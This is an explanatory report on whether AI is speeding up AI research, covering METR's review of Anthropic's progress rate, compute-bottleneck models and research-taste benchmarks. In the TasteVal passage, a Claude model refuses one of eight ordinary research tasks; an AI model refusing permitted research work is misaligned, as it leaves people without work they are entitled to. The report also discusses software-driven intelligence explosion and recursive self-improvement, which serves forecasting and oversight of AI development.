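METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But they thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in the filing for its stock-market listing. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

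The threshold leaves out the effect of growing compute. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic had eight times as much compute in two years and an uplift of 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, but AI labour would account for only just a doubling. A company could therefore develop AI much faster than before and still be below the threshold.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR published its main assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, which is roughly half a year of one person's work. The team saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, AI use, staff surveys, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica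 notes that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

METR based its public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI designed the index to combine many benchmarks into one score, so that old and new models can be placed on the same scale even when a test that was hard for one is trivial for the other. Anthropic's version, called AECI, adds internal benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores.

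METR plots each model's score against its date, fits one line to March 2024 through October 2025 and another to the period since, and divides the second slope by the first. The ratio is 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means that Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

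The ratio also falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

A more basic problem is that nobody can say whether raising the index from 150 to 155 takes as much research, or adds as much ability, as raising it from 130 to 135. METR also points out that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already solve nearly all the tasks in them. When scores are that high, a few more correct answers can reflect either a big improvement or luck. Because the tasks are well specified, companies can train on similar ones, so METR is unsure how much of the gain carries over to messier work.

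METR guesses AI is responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they saw "signs of life". If METR's guess is right, AI can speed up progress a lot while people still do the hardest parts.

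The public cannot check this guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything confidential, removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR listed in a table the evidence it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other AI developers move faster.

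The hidden evidence may be stronger than the public graph, but METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what to make of it.

METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

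The estimate surprised some people who were well placed to predict it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR therefore doesn't seem to have set out to find a doubling.

### What changed between April and November

The index had already shown nearly the same slope in April, so Anthropic's April judgement and METR's November estimate conflict less than they seem to. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave two calculations, which place the change in trend at different models. If the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changes at Claude Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

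The second figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which came out only two months after Opus 4.6. With releases that close together, a slightly earlier or later launch changes the slope a lot. The figure of 1.86 is more believable because it covers a longer period, but Mythos raises it too.

Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by its human researchers and gave no details. It also argued that even if AI had caused the steeper slope, earlier models would have been responsible, not Mythos. Greenblatt thinks this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models could already speed up research that much, a stronger one should speed it up more.

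Size is another possible explanation for the jump. Leaked information placed Mythos in a new tier above the Opus models. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was only about 1 point above the old trend, while Mythos was about 5.8 points above it. Better algorithms would normally have lifted both models, which suggests that much of the jump came from size. The comparison provides little evidence on whether Mythos sped up research, though, because Mythos had little time to help with Opus 4.7.

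If size were the whole explanation, later models should have improved from the new level at the old pace. Mowshowitz thinks size alone could still explain the released models, but not once METR's unreleased ones are included. He adds that these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's description of the acceleration as "sustained" has more support than it did in the spring, because Anthropic had one exceptional model in April and METR had several by October, which together were hard to explain as a single jump. The ratio barely changed, however.

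A jump may still account for part of the 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data quite well. He also found that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them. He takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. If so, the two unreleased models add less evidence for a steeper trend than two separate models would.

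Larger models can raise the slope even if METR is right that training compute did not grow faster than before. A company can reserve its growing supply of chips for one big model instead of several medium-sized ones, and that model will stand out above the trend. But if compute grows steadily, such a jump can't happen every few months, so another year of data should show whether the steeper slope was mostly a jump.

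### Did Anthropic catch up with an earlier speedup?

AI progress has accelerated sharply before, and coding agents had little to do with it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, and attributed that acceleration to reasoning models.

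A blogger known as nostalgebraist suggests that the same thing has now happened at Anthropic. In a November 2026 comment on the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he separates the index by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed nothing comparable that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, on both the public index and Anthropic's own. So each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic's speedup may have come later because it adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

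This would also help explain why METR's ratio drops to 1.4 when it includes every developer. OpenAI's steep rise in 2024 and 2025 falls in METR's earlier period, so including it makes progress in that period look faster and the recent acceleration look smaller.

OpenAI provides a rough test of whether agents were the main cause of Anthropic's speedup. Its researchers also rely heavily on agents, so if they were, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time. By nostalgebraist's reading of the public scores, OpenAI has had only one speedup. But it may be too early to see a second, because agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours than people did until June 2026, and a model takes months to build. Public scores also leave out each company's newest internal models, which made a difference to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

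The timing at Anthropic also makes it hard to credit AI with the start of the acceleration. In late 2025 the company's staff were producing about 2.5 times as much code as before. By Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas, this implies an uplift of 1.6 and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. By spring 2026 code output had grown eightfold, which implies progress 1.5 times as fast. Both speeds are below 1.9. In February, four months after METR's earlier period ended, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's research work.

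METR's account partly allows for this. METR attributes 80 per cent of the *current* acceleration to AI and accepts that other factors probably mattered in late 2025, so reasoning training could have started the faster pace and AI-assisted research sustained it. METR also saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, so it could examine nostalgebraist's explanation as outsiders can't. But the index alone isn't evidence for one explanation over the other, because it measures only how fast benchmark scores rise.

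The faster progress would matter for a takeoff even if AI did not cause it. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that either AI added more research labour than he had expected or a given amount of research produced more progress than he had thought, unless other inputs, such as hiring or experiment compute, also grew much faster.

### How productive would researchers have to be?

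Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate. If the pace of overall progress has doubled and training compute accounts for part of that progress, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. This gives labour a weight of one half, so the uplift is the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9.

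Cotra then raises this to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Before AI helped much, companies made up for the dwindling supply of easy discoveries by hiring more people and buying more chips. If compute doesn't grow faster, effective labour has to grow faster to sustain a faster pace of progress, so an uplift that doubled progress at first would no longer be enough months later. Cotra adds that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, though staff reports have overstated the gains before.

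An uplift of 10 in her sense, meaning researchers do everything ten times as fast, is extreme. It is about four times Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 from the spring.

Much of the difference comes from how one reads METR's uncertainty. The table below uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes METR's 80 per cent means that AI caused four fifths of the extra speed. It does not account for discoveries becoming harder to make.

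| Acceleration of overall progress | Part due to AI alone | Speed of algorithmic progress | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (METR's low case) | 1.24 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic's index) | 1.72 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 3 times (METR's high case) | 2.60 | 3.4 | 9.3 |

METR's range is therefore consistent with both Greenblatt's cautious view of uplift and something close to Cotra's. The central estimate requires an uplift of almost 4. That is more than Kwa inferred from code, but it is possible if agents now help with much more than coding or have improved a lot since the spring.

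The calculation changes if Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use a separate share of the company's chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to increase this share in proportion, since faster researchers are of little use if they can't test their ideas.

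If labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, Greenblatt's exponents imply that their contributions are in the ratio 55 to 45. Splitting METR's 80 per cent in that ratio attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI labour and 36 per cent to experiment compute. The central row of the table would then need an uplift of only 2.1, along with 2.1 times as much experiment compute as the old trend would have provided. An uplift of 2.1 is close to Kwa's estimate for coding agents, so METR's doubling may not require researchers to be anywhere near ten times as productive.

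Tadepalli infers this growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives instead of observing it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, lists some of his reservations. Extra chips may become more expensive as a company diverts them from training and from paying customers, so Anthropic may have added fewer than the simple model predicts. For AI labour to account for the full 80 per cent, though, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling. The summary also quotes a researcher who told METR that staff can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, which would use a lot of chips.

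One could still credit AI with all of Anthropic's acceleration, since the company would have had less reason to buy the extra experiment compute without agents to use it. But a software-driven intelligence explosion requires AI labour to speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips, and by Tadepalli's division less than half of the acceleration would count towards that. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing how its experiment compute has grown since 2024, but it has disclosed how it divides its chips for only one week, in July 2026.

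## Does limited compute for experiments hold research back?

Experiment compute, the computing power a company spends on testing research ideas, probably limits AI research more now that agents write most of the code. Nobody knows whether the limit is tight enough to prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion. The first estimate based on data from AI companies supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments need more compute as the largest models grow.

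### Why free labour might still have to wait

To find out whether a new training method will help, researchers usually have to train models with and without it, which occupies chips for hours or weeks. Tadepalli notes that chips are also of little use unless researchers supply ideas to test on them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats three uses of chips as separate potential bottlenecks. Experiment compute tests ideas, inference compute runs the agents that do research, and training compute produces the final model. Companies also need chips to serve customers. With a fixed stock of chips, a company can run more agents only by taking chips from another use or by running each agent with less compute.

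Cheaper agents add research labour but not experiments, so the two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* indicates that, across the industry, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that everyone at their company got 30 AI copies of themselves, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. That would be roughly 900 times as much labour.

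How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), here between labour and experiment compute. Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress assumes that σ is 1, but the CES function that Kwa used allows other values. The results below use that function with Greenblatt's weights, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, and assume that labour rises 900-fold while experiment compute stays the same.

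| Elasticity (σ) | Speed with 900 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 42 | none |
| 2 | 287 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, giving a company an unlimited supply of free researchers would little more than double its pace of algorithmic progress. If the elasticity is 1, the company would make decades of algorithmic progress in a year, at least until discoveries became harder to make.

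### Whitfill and Wu's model

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from how AI companies spend their money. In their model, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and the function F combines them with elasticity σ. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

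Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI arrives that can do everything a human researcher can. Each copy needs c units of compute to run, and better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. With H human researchers and an amount I of inference compute, the company's research labour is

L = H + A × I / c

Better algorithms therefore mean more researchers, who improve the algorithms further. All chips stay fixed, so any explosion has to come from software.

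If σ is below 1, F approaches a ceiling as labour grows, because the amount of experiment compute is fixed. Progress can then explode only if φ is above 1, but in that case a human staff of constant size could have caused an explosion without any AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

If the elasticity σ is above 1, labour can keep making up for missing compute. Whether progress explodes then depends on whether φ + λ is above 1, or equivalently whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. At exactly σ = 1, the condition is stricter, because λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight in research. A σ below 1 nearly rules out an explosion.

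In this model, "explosion" means growth that keeps accelerating without limit. If a company's research sped up tenfold and then could go no faster, that would not count as an explosion, but it would still fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year.

### Two ways to count experiments

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that companies try to do their research as cheaply as possible. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company should use more compute per employee, and the size of the shift gives the elasticity:

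ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If σ is 2.58, a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to compute prices increases compute per employee by 28 per cent, and compute's share of the budget rises. If σ is below 1, compute per employee rises by less than 10 per cent and compute's share of the budget falls.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that decade compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used so much more of it per employee that its share of spending rose. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

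But raw compute may be the wrong thing to count. An experiment that was informative when the largest models were small may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu's alternative version therefore replaces K in the function F with the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier:

E = x × K / T

T is the compute used to train frontier models, and x measures how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. A company with as much compute for experiments as for training can run one full-size experiment, or a thousand experiments a thousandth of that size. If the smaller runs are just as informative, x is 1,000.

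This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

The answer changes if we count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because compute became cheaper while those experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while frontier training runs come to use 100 times as much of it. An experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier size then costs ten times as much. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the price of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. If companies could easily have replaced those experiments with more researchers, that share should have fallen.

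Better algorithms don't remove this bottleneck by themselves. An algorithm that doubles the efficiency of training does so for both the experiment and the final run, so K/T stays the same. A company could use the gain to train an equally capable model on half the chips and use the other half for experiments, but it would then have to give up training a more capable one.

In a software-driven explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so neither raw compute nor the number of near-frontier experiments grows much. Both versions therefore describe the same shortage, but they lead to different conclusions from the past about how well researchers can work around it.

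### A small sample and uncertain prices

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods, with these results (standard errors in brackets):

| Analysis | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
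| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They call the results qualitatively similar, but changing the compute prices moves the raw-compute estimate from well above 1 to slightly below it. The new estimate is about one standard error from 1, so with those prices the data can't show whether the true value is above or below 1. This may matter less in practice than it seems, because in the formula with Greenblatt's weights, an elasticity of 0.89 and 900 times the labour would still make algorithmic progress 21 times as fast, and the ceiling would be about 780 times.

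The estimates that count frontier experiments are more stable but rest on weaker data, because companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

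The assumption also explains why this version accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the data. Experiment compute is always a third of training compute in the data, and training compute is one of the variables used to predict it.

The chip prices and wages are uncertain too. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used in each year. They used rental prices, although companies own many of their chips and get others through partnerships whose prices may not reflect market rates. They based many of the wages on job postings and salary websites, and assumed that salary was always 40 per cent of total pay, although employees also receive equity, which has become far more valuable. With only four companies, even the standard errors are unreliable.

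Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions, though they consider the data for raw compute better. But accounting for the size of training runs changed the result completely, which should not have happened if the raw-compute version were right. This is a reason to take the bottleneck seriously, though not to accept an elasticity of zero.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Near-frontier experiments matter more if the best ideas show their value only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tests of important innovations in small models, combined with estimates from the literature for others, explained less than a 100-fold gain.

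Most of the rest came from changes that help more at larger scales. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. With these changes included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for an almost 7,000-fold gain.

A method's advantage may not show up in small experiments. Suppose that two methods are equally good in a tiny test, but one becomes 50 per cent more efficient relative to the other with every tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who ran only the tiny test would drop that method, even though it would be about 11 times as efficient as the other in a training run a million times larger.

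This also makes past software progress a poor guide to how much software could improve without more chips. If an innovation becomes more valuable as training runs grow, part of the gain credited to algorithms depends on having more chips. Once training runs stop growing, that part of the gain stops too, however many agents are looking for new ideas. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most software progress may come from better data, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

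Researchers don't always need a frontier-sized run to find a method that improves with scale. They can use each method to train small models of several sizes and compare how quickly the results improve as the models grow, which is how Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's advantage over LSTMs. This works as long as the trend continues at larger sizes, but companies sometimes find that it doesn't.

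### How researchers could get by with fewer chips

Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could plausibly improve these methods. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this would raise x. A one-off rise from 1,000 to 10,000 would help as much as having ten times the experiment compute, but it would only delay the bottleneck. Agents would have to keep learning as much from ever smaller runs to remove it.

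Companies can also waste less compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected superhuman coders to run smaller experiments, lose fewer runs to bugs and test more in each run. Their guesses for these three gains multiply to between 1.6 and 6 times as much learned per chip. That would help a lot early in a takeoff, but it is far less than the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 that the AI 2027 scenario reaches later.

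Choosing better experiments has more potential. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, doubling the success rate is worth about as much as doubling the chips. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems can already outperform human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But in this example, even perfect selection would produce at most 20 times as many successes. To gain more, agents would need ideas that bring larger improvements when they succeed.

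Some advances need little experimental compute. An agent that rewrites a program to run faster can often check within minutes whether the output is still correct. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose improvements cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. Such savings free chips for other experiments. But the hardware limits how fast code can run, so this kind of progress eventually runs out.

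Groups with many researchers but few chips provide a rough test of how far ingenuity can replace experiments. James Bradbury argued against Aschenbrenner that tens of thousands of academics contribute little to frontier progress, which fits well with a compute bottleneck. But academics also lack the companies' code, data and unpublished results, so a shortage of chips may not be the main reason they contribute little.

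Some Chinese companies are in a similar position. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that companies with less compute find it harder to run experiments. They can partly make up for this through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation gives them some of the benefit of experiments run by companies with more compute, so these companies' success is only weak evidence that researchers can make progress with little compute.

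### Where Anthropic's chips go

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Research and development includes final training runs, so these figures don't show how much compute was available for testing ideas.

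Anthropic has also published a more detailed breakdown for 13 to 20 July. About 12 per cent of the compute for AI research and development went to "AI-driven" research and development and about 6 per cent to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

The meaning of the 12 per cent depends on what "AI-driven" covers. If it covers only running the agents, they use a small share of research compute, and Anthropic could double their number without taking much from experiments and training. If it also covers experiments that agents started on their own, the figure is weak evidence of how much compute automated labour uses. One week may also be unrepresentative, because a large training run starting or finishing can change all the shares.

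A series of such figures could test Whitfill and Wu's result. Their data end in 2024, and agents have since made research labour much cheaper. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes, companies should respond by spending a growing share of their research budgets on experiments. If they are good substitutes, the share spent on labour, including running agents, should grow instead. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the shares spent on people, data, experiment compute and inference compute for research.

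Budget shares also indicate how much labour matters. If the elasticity is 1 and companies spend efficiently, each input's share of the budget equals its weight in the formula. Barlark's AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post says that staff cost less than research compute in Epoch AI's estimates, which would put labour's weight below Greenblatt's 0.55. At a weight of 0.4, for example, ten times as much labour would make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, compared with 3.5 times at 0.55.

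AI companies can add to their stock of chips. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026). Higher prices may account for part of the growth in spending, but Anthropic will still have many more chips for experiments if it wants them.

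Such growth can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. These developers' compute can therefore keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips for now, but within a few years they may use so much of the total that their growth depends on how fast factories can make more chips.

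### Do researchers now wait for chips more than for code?

Some of Anthropic's researchers say that limited compute holds research back. Barlark's summary quotes one who told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said that Claude let people try many more experiments at once. The record number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI in August 2026 is similar evidence.

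A few quotations from about 15 interviews can't show how common this is, and more experiments don't necessarily mean longer queues. Still, one would expect this after agents removed the coding bottleneck. If a researcher can turn ten ideas into working code in the time one used to take, the company needs either ten times as many test runs or a better way to decide which ideas to test.

Lorica reports that METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Barlark says this finding covered experiment compute. Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can give its researchers more chips. If so, METR's finding is compatible with the researchers' complaints, because a company that is buying more compute can speed up over the year even if its researchers are short of it in a given week.

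METR's finding gives little support to the idea that AI progress could explode through software alone, because it concerns a company whose supply of chips is growing rapidly, and a software-driven explosion would have to continue without that growth. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine METR's reasoning. According to The Decoder, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress in Anthropic's own scenario of full recursive self-improvement.

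Companies could use their own records to check whether compute is holding research back, by comparing how long ready-to-run experiments wait for chips with how long chips sit idle because no code is ready. Measuring how much more agents could achieve with the same chips would be harder. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for direct tests because experts disagree so widely, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. A company could give some teams twice as many chips, others twice the budget for agents, and a third group both. If extra agents helped only the teams that also got extra chips, labour and experiments would be close complements, and limiting research compute would be an effective way to slow an intelligence explosion.

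## Can AI systems choose good research directions?

AI systems can now choose experiments more efficiently than human experts, as long as somebody else sets the problem and a reliable score shows whether each attempt helped. They are much weaker at judging research proposals and at answering open questions without a score. Research taste, the fourth premise of a rapid takeoff, covers all of these skills, so AI can look better than experts or barely competent depending on which skill a study tests.

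*TastyBench*, a forum post from December 2025, compares strategic taste to picking which mountain to climb and tactical taste to picking a way up. Most of the good evidence concerns tactical taste.

### Predicting which idea will work

Researchers could save computing power if they could predict which ideas would fail before testing them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules. A language model had to predict which idea did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea was newer than the model's training data.

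OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a tool for searching older papers, got about 52 per cent right. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs and their outcomes, it got 77 per cent. Wen and colleagues may slightly underrate untrained models when they describe them as no better than random guessing. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order, so a model guessing at random each time would have scored only 25 per cent.

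Twenty-five experts in language processing also judged 45 harder pairs, with five experts spending about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time, and the trained system was right 64.4 per cent of the time. The difference is only seven pairs, so luck may explain part of it. The experts' score is perhaps more surprising, because people who publish on these topics did no better than a coin toss. The trained system got 63.6 per cent right on a set of unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen before.

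### Picking the next step

Much of research consists of smaller decisions, such as what to try when a training run keeps crashing. Anthropic searched its researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and what the researcher had done.

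The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, to the researcher's choices 51 per cent of the time. By April 2026, the rate was 64 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. The increase is evidence that the models' judgement improved, but both rates are less impressive because the researcher had chosen poorly in every case. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

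Suppose a researcher chooses well in a share q of all such moments. Somebody who always followed Claude would then do better than the researcher in this share of them:

0.64 × (1 − q) + 0.20 × q

This exceeds one half only if q is below about 0.32, so the researcher would have to go astray more than two thirds of the time. The calculation is unfavourable to Claude, since a suggestion as good as an already strong move may not count as better, and the 20 per cent isn't specific to Mythos Preview. Claude can also be useful well short of this threshold if researchers can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Chan and colleagues cite the test as evidence that AI can sometimes tell better than experts which next steps are worth taking. The "sometimes" matters because a researcher doesn't know in advance when the AI's judgement will be better.

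### Designing a series of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models could make a long series of such decisions. It has eight new research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that companies can't train on them, but they published a similar one as an example. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to pick the 500 million that will best train a tiny model.

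The AI under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model gains little from being a better programmer. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and gave them the same budget and coding agent. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

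The main result is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needs / chip-hours the AI needs

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a given score and the AI needs 20 to reach the same score, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven of the tasks and refused to do the eighth. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The multiplier for the best models at each point in time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

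The quality of the final result, measured against the expert's final score, has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because progress usually slows towards the end of a run. If an expert spends the last 20 hours making tiny gains, a model that is only slightly better throughout can reach the same score in half the time. The three-month doubling therefore measures how quickly models are getting better at saving compute rather than how quickly their discoveries are improving.

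The tasks also come with a clear score, which much frontier research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The human baseline came from the version with a visible score, and the experts' performance might have fallen just as much without it.

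The logs show one clear human advantage, which is that the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake random variation for a real improvement.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and most of the better ones combined published methods. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned an existing recipe and 8 per cent changed a known component. Forty hours on one chip may favour this kind of work, in which case the result is weak evidence on whether AI can invent something when invention is needed.

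Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from these runs. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of guessing that each score will match the previous one and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap around October 2030. Their predictions are improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier is growing, which suggests that the models' efficiency comes more from reacting well to results than from predicting them.

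### Judging and proposing ideas

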